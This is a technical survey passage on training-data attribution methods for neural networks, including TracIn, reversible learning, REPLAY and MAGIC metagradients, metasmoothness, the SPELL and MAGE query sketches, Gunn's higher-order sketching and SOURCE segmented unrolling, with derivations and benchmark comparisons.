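Both gradients come from the step at which the model trained on the example, so each term estimates the effect of removing the example if training had stopped right after that step. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that HyDRA without weight decay differs from TracIn only in using the query gradient from the end of training.

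Pruthi and colleagues wanted to divide the total fall in a test example's loss among the training examples, not to predict the effect of removing one. They consider removal a worse measure when the data contains near-copies, which can hide each other's effects. The two aims can give very different numbers. Take the order 4, 2, 6 again, with half the squared distance to 6 as the query. This loss falls from 18 to 8 on the first step, stays at 8 on the second, and falls to 2 on the third. An exact division therefore assigns 10 of the 16 points of improvement to the 4. Yet if we skip the 4, the final loss rises only from 2 to 3.125, because the last step removes most of the difference.

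In practice, TracIn sums the gradient products at a handful of checkpoints, whether or not the example was in a batch nearby. Two identical examples therefore get the same score wherever they appeared in training, as they do with the classical formula. Pruthi and colleagues see this as an advantage because another run would use a different order. In a test of finding labeling errors in CIFAR-10, where 10% of the labels were wrong, TracIn put more than 80% of the mislabeled images in the top fifth of its ranking. The classical formula put less than half there, but it was too computationally demanding for the researchers to apply beyond the network's last layer.

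In the appendix of their 2024 paper, Bae and colleagues compared these methods against retraining on random halves of Fashion-MNIST. The linear datamodeling scores were 0.16 for HyDRA, 0.20 for TracIn, 0.30 for the classical formula and 0.46 for their own method, which approximates the curvature over a few stretches of the run. They conclude that an accurate approximation of the Hessian is important. The comparison covers only one dataset and doesn't isolate the Hessian's effect, because the methods differ in other ways. Still, HyDRA used the parameters from every step and did worse than the classical formula, which used only the final parameters but kept the curvature. The high correlation that Chen and colleagues found between HyDRA's two versions is therefore weak evidence of how well either predicts retraining.

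## Computing the exact gradient through a whole training run

The backward pass in the previous section gives the exact derivative for plain SGD, but it requires the parameters from every training step. Hara and colleagues could store them all because their networks were small. For a large model, storing them is the main obstacle to an exact calculation.

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) studied the trade-off between running the chain rule forward and backward through training in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*. Forward mode, as in HyDRA, can discard old states but keeps a vector for every training example, whereas reverse mode, as in Hara and colleagues' algorithm, keeps only one vector per query.

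Reverse mode needs the training states in the opposite order from how training produces them. The gradient and curvature at a step depend on the parameters at that step, which training has since overwritten. Standard differentiation software records every intermediate result, which would take terabytes even for a toy network trained on handwritten digits, according to Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. Handling one training step at a time reduces this to one saved state per step, but that is still too much for a large model. Adam's state holds three numbers per parameter, or 12 gigabytes for a billion parameters at four bytes per number, so 100,000 steps would fill 1.2 petabytes.

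### Running training in reverse

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, avoided storing the states by running training backward from its end point. This is impossible for plain SGD, because undoing a step requires the gradient at the previous parameters, which are the very thing we are trying to find. SGD with momentum also keeps a velocity $v$, a running average of past gradients, and moves the parameters along it:

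$$v_{k+1} = \gamma v_k - (1-\gamma)\nabla L(\theta_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta_k v_{k+1}.$$

The velocity gives the last move, so we can subtract that move to recover $\theta_k$, compute the gradient there, and solve the left-hand equation for $v_k$.

Reversing the training run fails with ordinary computer arithmetic. Each training step multiplies the velocity by $\gamma$ and rounds the result, and each reverse step divides by $\gamma$, which magnifies the rounding error. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a hundred reverse steps magnify an error about 38,000 times. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore stored the velocity as integers and saved the remainder that rounding would otherwise discard at each training step. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the remainders average about 0.15 bits per number per step, which takes roughly 200 times less memory than saving a 32-bit number each time.

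They used the method to tune settings such as the learning rate at every step, in training runs of 100 steps on 10,000 handwritten digits. They noted that the same calculation gives gradients with respect to the weighting of the training data. At 0.15 bits per parameter per step, even a run with a billion parameters and 100,000 steps would need only about two terabytes, so memory was no longer the main problem. But Engstrom and colleagues note that the method requires a number format that large-scale training doesn't support. It also excludes any optimizer whose steps can't be reversed.

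### Recomputing the states with REPLAY

Another option is to save a few states and recompute the rest by rerunning parts of training. Maclaurin and colleagues had dismissed this as needing too much memory for networks trained on thousands of batches. Engstrom and colleagues made it practical with an algorithm called REPLAY, which repeats the process within ever shorter stretches of the run.

For example, a run of eight steps starts at $S_0$ and ends at $S_8$, where $S_k$ is the optimizer state before step $k$. The backward pass uses $S_7$ first, then $S_6$, and so on down to $S_0$. REPLAY saves $S_4$, the middle of the run, then $S_6$, the middle of the second half, and then $S_7$. It deletes each state after its last use.

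| Training steps run | States in storage | Steps then differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps from $S_0$ to $S_8$ (the original run) | $S_0, S_4$ | None; $S_8$ gives the query gradient |
| 3 steps from $S_4$ to $S_7$ | $S_0, S_4, S_6, S_7$ | 7, then 6 |
| 1 step from $S_4$ to $S_5$ | $S_0, S_4, S_5$ | 5, then 4 |
| 3 steps from $S_0$ to $S_3$ | $S_0, S_2, S_3$ | 3, then 2 |
| 1 step from $S_0$ to $S_1$ | $S_0, S_1$ | 1, then 0 |

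REPLAY recomputes eight steps in total and never holds more than four of these states at once. Doubling the length of the run adds one level to the tree, which requires saving one more state and recomputing at most one more training run's worth of steps. A run of $T$ steps therefore requires on the order of $T + T\log T$ steps of computation and $\log T$ saved states.

Splitting each stretch into $k$ parts instead of two makes the tree shallower. The number of saved states is about $k\log_k T$, and the total computation is at most about $1+\log_k T$ training runs. For 100,000 steps and $k=10$, that means about 50 states and six runs, so the billion-parameter model with Adam would need 600 gigabytes of storage instead of 1.2 petabytes. *Bergson* offers another scheme, in which computation grows only in proportion to the length of the run and storage grows with its square root, or roughly 316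 states for 100,000 steps.

REPLAY returns the exact gradient only if the recomputed states match the originals. The rerun must therefore use the same batches, random image crops and other random values as the original run.

### The MAGIC recursion

A metagradient is the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. If that choice is the vector of data weights, the metagradient is the influence function, so Ilyas and Engstrom could apply REPLAY directly to attribution. They named both the method and their paper MAGIC.

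Let $h_k(S_k, w)$ be the complete update at step $k$, which turns the state $S_k$ into $S_{k+1}$ and depends on the weights of the examples in the batch. MAGIC works as follows:

1. Set $\Delta_T = \nabla_S\,\phi(S_T)$, the gradient of the query with respect to the final state.
2. For each step $k$ from $T-1$ down to 0, recover $S_k$ and its batch, and compute

$$c_k = \nabla_w\big[h_k(S_k,w)^\top \Delta_{k+1}\big], \qquad \Delta_k = \nabla_{S}\big[h_k(S_k,w)^\top \Delta_{k+1}\big],$$

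   treating $\Delta_{k+1}$ as a constant.
3. Add up the vectors $c_k$. Their sum is the influence function, with one entry per training example.

The vector $\Delta_k$ measures how much the query would change if we nudged the state at step $k$ and let training continue. The vector $c_k$ measures how much the data weights affect the query through step $k$ alone. As before, the predicted effect of removing an example is minus its entry in the sum. For plain SGD, $\Delta_k$ is the vector $u$ from the previous section, and MAGIC gives the same scores as Hara and colleagues' algorithm with the signs reversed. Unlike their algorithm, MAGIC can handle long runs without storing every state and works with other optimizers.

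For Adam the state is $S_k = (\theta_k, m_k, v_k)$, where $m$ is now a running average of the gradient $g$ and $v$ a running average of its square. The formula printed in the MAGIC paper has $m$ and $v$ in each other's places. The standard update, without weight decay or the correction that Adam applies in its first steps, is

$$m_{k+1} = \beta_1 m_k + (1-\beta_1)g_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = \beta_2 v_k + (1-\beta_2)g_k^2,$$

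$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\,\frac{m_{k+1}}{\sqrt{v_{k+1}+\epsilon_{\text{root}}}+\epsilon}.$$

Removing an example from one batch changes both averages, which go on affecting the parameters in later steps. With $\beta_1 = 0.95$, more than a third of the change in $m$ remains after 20 steps. The vector $\Delta_k$ therefore needs entries for $m$ and $v$ as well as for the parameters.

The constant $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ is an addition to ordinary Adam. Without it, the derivative of the square root is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, which becomes infinite as $v$ approaches zero. Setting $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ to $10^{-6}$ limits the derivative to 500. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter language model on arithmetic and found that the usable range can be narrow. With the constant at zero, some scores were infinite or undefined. At $10^{-6}$, the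 scores for a short stretch of training had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, but at $10^{-4}$ the model no longer learned arithmetic.

### Metasmoothness

Even an exact gradient can be useless for prediction. When Maclaurin and colleagues trained a small network for 50 steps at various learning rates, the final loss at high rates changed so erratically that its gradient was uninformative about the broader trend. The same problem can arise with data weights. If halving an example's weight and removing the example have unrelated effects, no linear prediction from the starting point will match both.

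Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if small changes to its inputs, such as the data weights, change the metagradient only slightly. To measure this, they train three models: one with the original weights $w$, one with the weights moved a small distance $h$ in some direction $v$, and one with the weights moved twice as far. The rate at which the slope changes is then about

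$$\frac{\big|f(w+2hv) - 2f(w+hv) + f(w)\big|}{h^2},$$

where $f$ is the query value after training, and a smaller result means smoother training. The measurement doesn't use the metagradient at all, so numerical errors in REPLAY can't affect it.

This number depends on the query and is hard to interpret on its own, so they also define a score based on the parameters of the three models. Let $\theta^{(0)}$, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$ be those parameters. For each parameter $j$, the score checks whether the second move changed it in the same direction as the first, and gives more weight to parameters that changed more overall:

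$$\hat{S} = \frac{\sum_j d_j\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\theta^{(1)}_j-\theta^{(0)}_j\big)\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\theta^{(2)}_j-\theta^{(1)}_j\big)}{\sum_j d_j}, \qquad d_j = \big|\theta^{(2)}_j-\theta^{(0)}_j\big|.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher means smoother. Suppose a model has two parameters. The first goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.3, so its changes have the same sign and its weight is 0.3. The second goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.1, so its changes have opposite signs and its weight is 0.1. The score is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.4, or 0.5.

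Engstrom and colleagues measured this score for many versions of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the pixels of 1,000 training images rather than the data weights, and tested one random direction per version. Standard training was not metasmooth. Widening the layers and scaling down the network's final output made training smoother, and batch size also mattered. Batch normalization rescales the values inside the network using the average and spread of the batch. Training was smoother when they placed it before each layer's nonlinear function rather than after. For language models trained with Adam, they used the same score to choose $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ and the learning rate together. Training was less smooth when the peak learning rate was much higher or lower than the chosen one.

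These changes reduce accuracy only slightly. In one experiment, a metasmooth classifier reached 92.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.8% for a standard one. The larger drawback for attribution is that a developer can't make a finished training run smooth. They can train a smooth version and compute its influence function, but the result describes the new model, not the one they deployed. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that switching to another attribution method that adds up scores for individual examples wouldn't help, because no such method will predict well without smoothness.

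As a workaround, they suggest training normally for a few hundred steps, then treating the resulting parameters as the starting point and attributing only what follows. In their experience this is enough to make training smooth. However, the scores then leave out everything the model learned in those early steps. In a single-epoch run of 100,000 steps, skipping 300 steps leaves 0.3% of the examples without a score. Their ResNet-9 run lasted only 600 steps, so skipping 300 would ignore the first six of its 12 epochs. An example's score would then describe the effect of removing it from only the last six epochs.

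### Tests against retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by randomly removing training data in three settings, and reported the linear datamodeling score averaged over queries. They compared it with two baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC. TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. EK-FAC is the modified classical formula that Grosse and colleagues had applied to large language models.

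The image classifier on which MAGIC scored 0.96 for 1% removals, and the best baseline 0.25, was a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The queries were the losses on 50 test images. The test on Gemma-2B, where MAGIC scored 0.97, used low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a model whose original parameters stay unchanged. The adapters were trained on about 270,000 examples of instructions with responses, and the queries were the losses on 32 multiple-choice exam questions.

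In the remaining test, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters, for four epochs on 4,608 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. MAGIC's predictions were again close to perfect when only a small part of the training data was removed. *Bergson* reports repeating this experiment with a separate implementation, 50 queries and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.983, compared with 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.387 for SOURCE, the approximate unrolling method of Bae and colleagues.

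MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. The baselines' predictions were off by so much that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plots. The linear datamodeling score depends only on rank, so it understates MAGIC's advantage for anyone who needs to know how much a loss would rise.

The comparison favors MAGIC in another respect. The retrained models all follow the particular run that MAGIC differentiates, whereas the baselines estimate what happens on average over many runs, so part of the gap comes from the choice of counterfactual rather than the quality of the approximation. The scores also apply only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues computed scores for the same blocks of text under different batch sizes, optimizers or values of $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09.

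The tests also covered a limited range of training runs. The ResNet-9 run took 600 steps, and the GPT-2 run in *Bergson* took only 288. Lee and colleagues found that over a run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the backward pass grew until they overflowed. In the Gemma and GPT-2 experiments, the models were already pretrained, so the scores cover only the fine-tuning data.

### What "near-optimal" means

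Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC as near-optimal, but its accuracy declines as they remove more data. The rank correlation was nearly perfect when they removed 1% of the data and noticeably lower when they removed 20%. They explain that MAGIC is "in some sense optimal among linear predictors" because it has the correct slope at the full dataset, but the true function curves away from that straight line as more examples are removed.

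An exact derivative can still give an inaccurate prediction. Suppose the one-parameter model trains on the same point ten times with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the point, leaving 35% of the original distance at the end. If we give the point a weight $w$, the remaining fraction is $(1-0.1w)^{10}$, and its derivative at $w=1$ is −0.39. Extrapolating linearly to $w=0$, which removes the point, predicts that 74% of the distance would remain. The actual figure is 100%, because the parameter would never move. Deng and colleagues found that this kind of linearization error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the removal.

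MAGIC is not necessarily the best linear predictor for large removals. One could instead remove a random 20% of the data, retrain, repeat this many times, and fit a linear function to the results. With enough retrained models, that function would predict other random 20% removals at least as well as MAGIC, which uses the slope at the full dataset, because the fit would take the curvature into account. But it would require far more computation. "Near-optimal" is therefore a reasonable description of MAGIC for small removals, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for removals as large as 20%.

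Random removals are also an easier test than removing a group of related examples, such as every copy of an article. In the one test of deliberate removal in *Bergson*, the researchers fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from texts related to biosecurity. They used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the model's performance on biosecurity questions. Retraining without those tokens raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. The scores clearly identified influential text, but the test doesn't show whether they predicted the size of the effect.

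### Cost per query

Each MAGIC query takes as much computation as three to five training runs. Part of this goes to recomputing the states, and the rest goes to differentiating the updates, which themselves contain gradients. According to Engstrom and colleagues, differentiating the updates takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary gradient calculation. Their implementation also requires 32-bit or similar arithmetic and can't use the specialized software that speeds up normal training.

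That amount of computation covers every training example and every possible subset, so it compares well with retraining when someone wants to consider many removals. For one query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC needed about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and Ilyas and Engstrom describe TRAK and EK-FAC as 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while that of TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant. Using MAGIC to explain 50 test losses separately would take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs.

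A query can also be the average loss over a whole test set. This needs only one backward pass but doesn't show which training examples affected which test item. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate scores for many queries using fewer backward passes than there are queries, each through a weighted combination of queries.

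## Answering many queries with few replays

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every query, so explaining 500 test losses takes as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. In their 2026 work on sketched metadifferentiation, Chen and colleagues looked for a way to estimate all 500 answers from far fewer passes. They call each pass a replay, which is unrelated to Rege's counterfactual of the same name.

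### One replay can measure a mixture of queries

The influence matrix $Y$ has one row for each query and one column for each training example. Each entry is the derivative of that query with respect to that example's data weight, so one MAGIC replay returns one row. For 500 queries and 50,000 training images, the matrix has 25 million entries.

By the chain rule, each row is a product of two parts. Let $v_q$ be the gradient of query $q$ at the final parameters, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the final parameters respond to each data weight. Row $q$ is then $v_q^\top J$. A replay takes a vector the size of the model and multiplies it by $J$, without ever writing $J$ out. The vector doesn't have to come from a single query. If we feed in a weighted sum of query gradients, we get the same weighted sum of rows:

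$$(z_1 v_1 + \dots + z_k v_k)^\top J = z_1 Y_1 + \dots + z_k Y_k.$$

The sum alone doesn't determine each query's share. Suppose there are two queries and two training examples, and a replay of the sum returns (4, 4). The two queries' rows could be (3, 1) and (1, 3), or (3, 3) and (1, 1).

Chen and colleagues estimate each row by its projection, the closest linear combination of the measurements. This requires the dot product of the unknown row with each measurement $u$, which is $v_q^\top (Ju)$. The vector $Ju$ is the same for every query, and a single forward-mode pass computes it by tracking how the final parameters shift when all the data weights are nudged at once, each in proportion to its entry in $u$. Multiplying $Ju$ by each query gradient $v_q$ then gives the dot product for that query.

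Each query's share is its dot product with (4, 4) divided by 32, the squared length of (4, 4). In the first case of the example, both dot products are 16, so both shares are 0.5 and both estimates are (2, 2). Distinguishing the queries then requires another replay. In the second case, the dot products are 24 and 8, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the estimates match both rows exactly.

### Choosing the mixtures

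The best mixtures to measure depend on what the estimates are for. If $\hat{Y}_q$ is the projection of row $Y_q$, then

$$\text{squared error} = \|Y_q\|^2 - \|\hat{Y}_q\|^2, \qquad \text{LDS} \approx \frac{\|\hat{Y}_q\|}{\|Y_q\|}.$$

The approximation for the linear datamodeling score (LDS) treats MAGIC's predictions as the true results of retraining and replaces rank correlation with ordinary correlation. It also assumes that the entries in each row average about zero. The total squared error depends mostly on the rows with the largest norms, whereas the LDS weights every query equally.

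Suppose one query has a row of length 100, and two others share a perpendicular row of length 1. A single replay that measures the long row captures 10,000 of the 10,002 units of squared length but gives useless predictions for the other two queries. A single replay that measures the short row captures only 2 units but predicts two of the three queries perfectly.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose MAGE, which aims to recover the matrix, and SPELL, which aims for a high LDS. If the matrix were known, a singular value decomposition would give the best mixtures for either purpose. Since it isn't, both methods instead use the query gradients, each of which takes only one ordinary gradient calculation.

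MAGE first picks the mixture of queries with the largest combined gradient, among mixtures whose squared coefficients sum to 1. It then repeatedly picks the one with the largest combined gradient among those perpendicular to all earlier picks. These mixtures are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of dot products between query gradients. They are good choices if queries with similar gradients also have similar rows.

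SPELL tries to give all queries equal weight by dividing each one by the length of its row. It estimates that length from the part of the row that earlier replays have measured. A length estimated too low would give a query far too much weight, so SPELL raises the lowest tenth of the estimates to the tenth percentile. It follows MAGE for the first 10 replays, or the first 10% if that is more, because the early estimates are unreliable. After that, it removes the part of the gradients that earlier replays have covered and picks the largest rescaled mixture from what remains.

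### What a tenfold saving costs

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on a ResNet-9 trained for 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters. They pretrained the language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, then fine-tuned it for 256 steps on 2,048 more passages, and attributed only the fine-tuning run. Each language-model query was the loss on a single token. They computed the full influence matrix for comparison. They also retrained 300 models, each with a random 1% of the training data removed, keeping all other randomness fixed.

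The table gives the results for 500 queries. A reconstruction error of 0 means a perfect copy of the matrix, and a matrix of zeros would have an error of 1.

| Method | Replays | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, TinyStories | Reconstruction error, CIFAR-10 | Reconstruction error, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay 50 of the queries individually | 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
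| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |

SPELL uses 90% fewer replays than MAGIC, but its score is more than 60% lower. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, SPELL's score of 0.34 means it orders about 61% of pairs of training subsets correctly, compared with 87% for MAGIC's score of 0.91 and 50% for guessing. Doubling the number of replays to 100 raises SPELL's score to only about half of MAGIC's. With 50 replays, the computational saving is slightly less than tenfold because each replay also needs a forward-mode pass.

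MAGE was the best practical method for recovering the matrix but no better than random mixtures at predicting retraining, because the longest rows dominate the reconstruction error. In a larger CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 queries, row lengths spanned more than eight orders of magnitude, and the longest quarter of rows held 99.2% of the total squared length. With 500 replays, MAGE's reconstruction error for the matrix was below 0.5%, but its average error relative to each query's own row was 45%. Its LDS was 0.92 for the quarter of queries with the longest rows and 0.35 for the quarter with the shortest. SPELL's scores were more even, at 0.76 and 0.59. MAGIC scored 0.88 on the shortest quarter, so queries with short rows can be predicted.

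A developer can check for this imbalance before running any replays by comparing the lengths of the queries' gradients. Ranking queries by gradient length gave almost the same order as ranking them by row length, with correlations of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on TinyStories.

If only a few queries matter, replaying them individually is better than using mixtures. The 50 queries replayed individually get MAGIC's full accuracy, but the other 450 average about 0.15 on CIFAR-10. SPELL is useful when all 500 queries matter and rough answers are good enough.

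It is less clear that SPELL beats methods that don't use replays, because Chen and colleagues didn't include any in their comparison. The best such methods scored 0.25 in the CIFAR-10 test by Ilyas and Engstrom and 0.387 in the GPT-2 test in *Bergson*, but the set-ups differ.

Retraining on random subsets and fitting a linear function to the results also works for any number of queries at once. If the examples' effects add up, the approximation above gives an LDS of about $\sqrt{m/n}$ for $m$ retrained models and $n$ training examples. With 250 models, that would be 0.35 on TinyStories, close to SPELL's 0.39, but only 0.07 on CIFAR-10, which has far more training examples. Replays therefore have the clearest advantage over retraining when the dataset is large.

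### Predicting deletions without adding up influences

SPELL and MAGE estimate the same linear prediction as MAGIC, so even a perfect estimate of the matrix would leave that prediction's errors in place. Gunn (2026) objects in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that extra computation cannot reduce those errors. In particular, a linear prediction ignores interactions between training examples, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out.

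Gunn keeps the interactions by using higher-order derivatives. Let $x_i = 1 - w_i$ be the amount of example $i$ that we remove, so that 0 is normal training and 1 is removal. The query value is then

$$f(x) = f(0) + \sum_i a_i x_i + \sum_{i,j} b_{ij}\, x_i x_j + \cdots$$

The first sum is the linear prediction, the second covers pairs of examples, and later terms cover larger groups. For example, if deleting either of two copies of an article changes nothing but deleting both raises the loss by 1, then $f(x) = f(0) + x_1 x_2$. The linear prediction for deleting both is no change, and the pair term adds the missing increase of 1.

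The difficulty is the number of coefficients. A million training examples have a trillion coefficients for pairs alone. Gunn therefore computes a sketch, a small set of random measurements from which one can estimate any particular sum of coefficients:

1. Draw a random direction $\psi$, a vector of length 1 with one complex number for each training example.
2. Run training with removal amounts $z\psi$, where $z$ is a symbol rather than a number. Every quantity in the run becomes a polynomial in $z$, cut off at some degree $s$.
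3. Store the final parameters, which are now polynomials too. Repeat for $K$ directions.
4. To predict the effect of deleting a set $D$, evaluate the query on each stored model. The result is a polynomial whose coefficient on $z^r$, written $c_{j,r}$ for direction $j$, combines all the order-$r$ coefficients of $f$.
5. Estimate the order-$r$ term for deleting $D$ by

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\binom{n+r-1}{r}\, c_{j,r}\,\langle\psi_j, \mathbf{1}_D\rangle^r,$$

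   where $\langle\psi_j, \mathbf{1}_D\rangle$ adds up the complex conjugates of the entries of $\psi_j$ for the deleted examples. Add the terms for all orders up to $s$.

In practice, Gunn takes the median of several averages to limit the effect of outliers. The directions must be complex because the square of a real number is never negative. With real directions, the squares for different examples would not cancel on average, and one example's coefficient would affect the estimate for another. Complex squares can have any phase, so the unwanted terms average to zero.

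The first three steps don't depend on the query, so a developer could run the compute-heavy part once and later ask about outputs nobody had thought of at the time. MAGIC, by contrast, requires the query before its backward pass can start.

### The stability assumption

The sketch works only if the higher-order coefficients shrink quickly. Gunn calls $f$ stable with bound $\alpha$ if, for every order $r \geq 1$ and every $B > 0$,

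$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \leq \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r},$$

where $\|T^{(r)}\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all order-$r$ coefficients. Deleting $d$ examples can multiply the order-$r$ term by as much as $d^{r/2}$. For 18 deletions, that is a factor of about 4.2 for each additional order, so the coefficients have to shrink faster than that. Stability is also stricter than requiring small changes in the data to have small effects, because a great many tiny interactions can add up to a large norm.

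Gunn proves that, for a stable $f$, the prediction error is at most $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4\sqrt{d})$ with probability $1-\delta$. Ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, the precomputation takes about $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ times as much computation as training, and requires as much storage as that many models. Each prediction takes about $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ times as much computation as reading the deleted examples and evaluating the query once. More computation can make the error as small as desired, unlike with a linear prediction, but halving the error takes four times as many directions.

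The constants are large enough that, with the settings in Gunn's proof, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ require more than 80,000 directions, each with its own training run on polynomials. The guarantee also bounds the absolute error, not the error relative to the effect, so it is more useful for deletions with large effects than for deleting a single document among millions.

The supporting experiments are tiny. They use Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, a 200-line program that trains a one-layer language model with 4,192 parameters on a list of names. Gunn ran it for 1,000 steps, with one name per step, after changing Adam's constant and the network's nonlinear function to make training smoother. The estimated coefficient norms fell faster than exponentially over the first 100 orders, as stability requires.

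Gunn then predicted the loss on the name "max" after deleting the 18 names that contain an "x". The linear prediction was inaccurate even when computed exactly, and adding higher-order terms corrected it. A sketch with 500 directions also did better with higher-order terms, even though they made its estimates noisier. Those 500 directions took at least as much computation as 500 ordinary training runs, while retraining without the 18 names takes one run. Gunn didn't measure how the coefficients change as the model or dataset grows, so there is no evidence yet that large training runs are stable enough for the method.

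A later experiment used a larger model but removed parts of a prompt instead of training data. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested a Llama model with about a billion parameters on a prompt with 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. They measured that passage's effect directly and sketched the rest, whose coefficients shrank over the four orders tested. They also reduced the noise by combining Gunn's polynomials with backpropagation, so the number of evaluations needed grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. But backpropagation has to start from a particular query, so using it for training data would lose the ability to choose the query later.

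## Approximating the run in a few segments

SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation), which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a handful of checkpoints, whereas MAGIC, SPELL and Gunn's sketch work through every training step. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. The chain rule over thousands of steps then reduces to a short formula much like the one for classical influence functions.

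### Deriving the formula

Exact unrolling gives the shift in the final parameters from removing an example from one step of SGD. To estimate the effect of removing it from the whole run, we add up the shifts from all its appearances:

$$\Delta\theta_T \approx \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\,J_{k+1:T}\,g_k.$$

Here $g_k$ is the example's gradient at step $k$, $\delta_k$ is 1 if the batch contains the example and 0 otherwise, and $J_{k+1:T}$ is the product of the factors $I-\eta H$ for all steps after $k$.

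SOURCE averages this shift over random batch selections. A random batch of $B$ examples from a dataset of $N$ contains the example $B/N$ times on average, so the batch size cancels and leaves a factor of $1/N$.

Now cut the run into $L$ segments. Let $S_\ell$ be the product of all the factors in segment $\ell$, which describes what the segment does to a shift that existed before it began. Let $r_\ell$ be the shift that the example's appearances within the segment have produced by the segment's end. This shift then passes through all the later segments, so the total is

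$$\Delta\theta_T \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} S_L S_{L-1}\cdots S_{\ell+1}\, r_\ell.$$

So far we have only regrouped the sum. To average it, SOURCE treats the segments as statistically independent, so it can average each factor separately. Within a segment, it replaces the Hessian, the gradient and the learning rate with their averages $\bar H$, $\bar g$ and $\bar\eta$, and treats different steps as independent. Steps in a real run aren't independent, because the parameters barely move from one step to the next.

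With these approximations, a segment of $K$ steps multiplies an earlier shift by the same matrix $K$ times:

$$\bar S = (I-\bar\eta\bar H)^K \approx \exp(-\bar\eta K\bar H).$$

The example's own contribution is a geometric series, because the shift from the segment's last step passes through no further factors, the one before it through one, and so on:

$$\bar r = \frac{\bar\eta}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^j\,\bar g \approx \frac{1}{N}\big(I-\exp(-\bar\eta K\bar H)\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g.$$

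Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, these matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. The segment preserves a fraction $\exp(-\bar\eta K\sigma)$ of any earlier shift, and multiplies the example's average gradient by

$$F(\sigma)=\frac{1-\exp(-\bar\eta K\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

For example, a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 has $\bar\eta K = 10$:

| Curvature | Fraction of earlier shift preserved | Contribution, $F(\sigma)$ | Classical inverse, $1/\sigma$ | Damped inverse, $1/(\sigma+0.1)$ |
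|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Infinite | 10 |

The classical formula and SOURCE agree where the curvature is high, because 100 steps are enough for the parameters to settle there. At a curvature of 0.001, the classical formula gives a response 100 times larger than SOURCE's, because it describes how far the minimum would move, and a run of 100 steps ends long before the parameters reach it. Even with no curvature, 100 steps of size 0.1 can move the parameters only 10 times the average gradient.

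### Damping as a sign of finite training

The last column of the table is an ordinary damped influence function with a damping term of $1/(\bar\eta K)$. It is never more than 23% below SOURCE's function, so SOURCE with a single segment is nearly the same as a damped influence function, except that it uses the average gradient and curvature over the run instead of the final ones.

Researchers usually tune the size of the damping by hand. In Bae and colleagues' derivation, damping appears because training stopped after a finite number of steps, and its size depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. With AdamW, damping also varies between parameters and is smaller for those that take larger steps.

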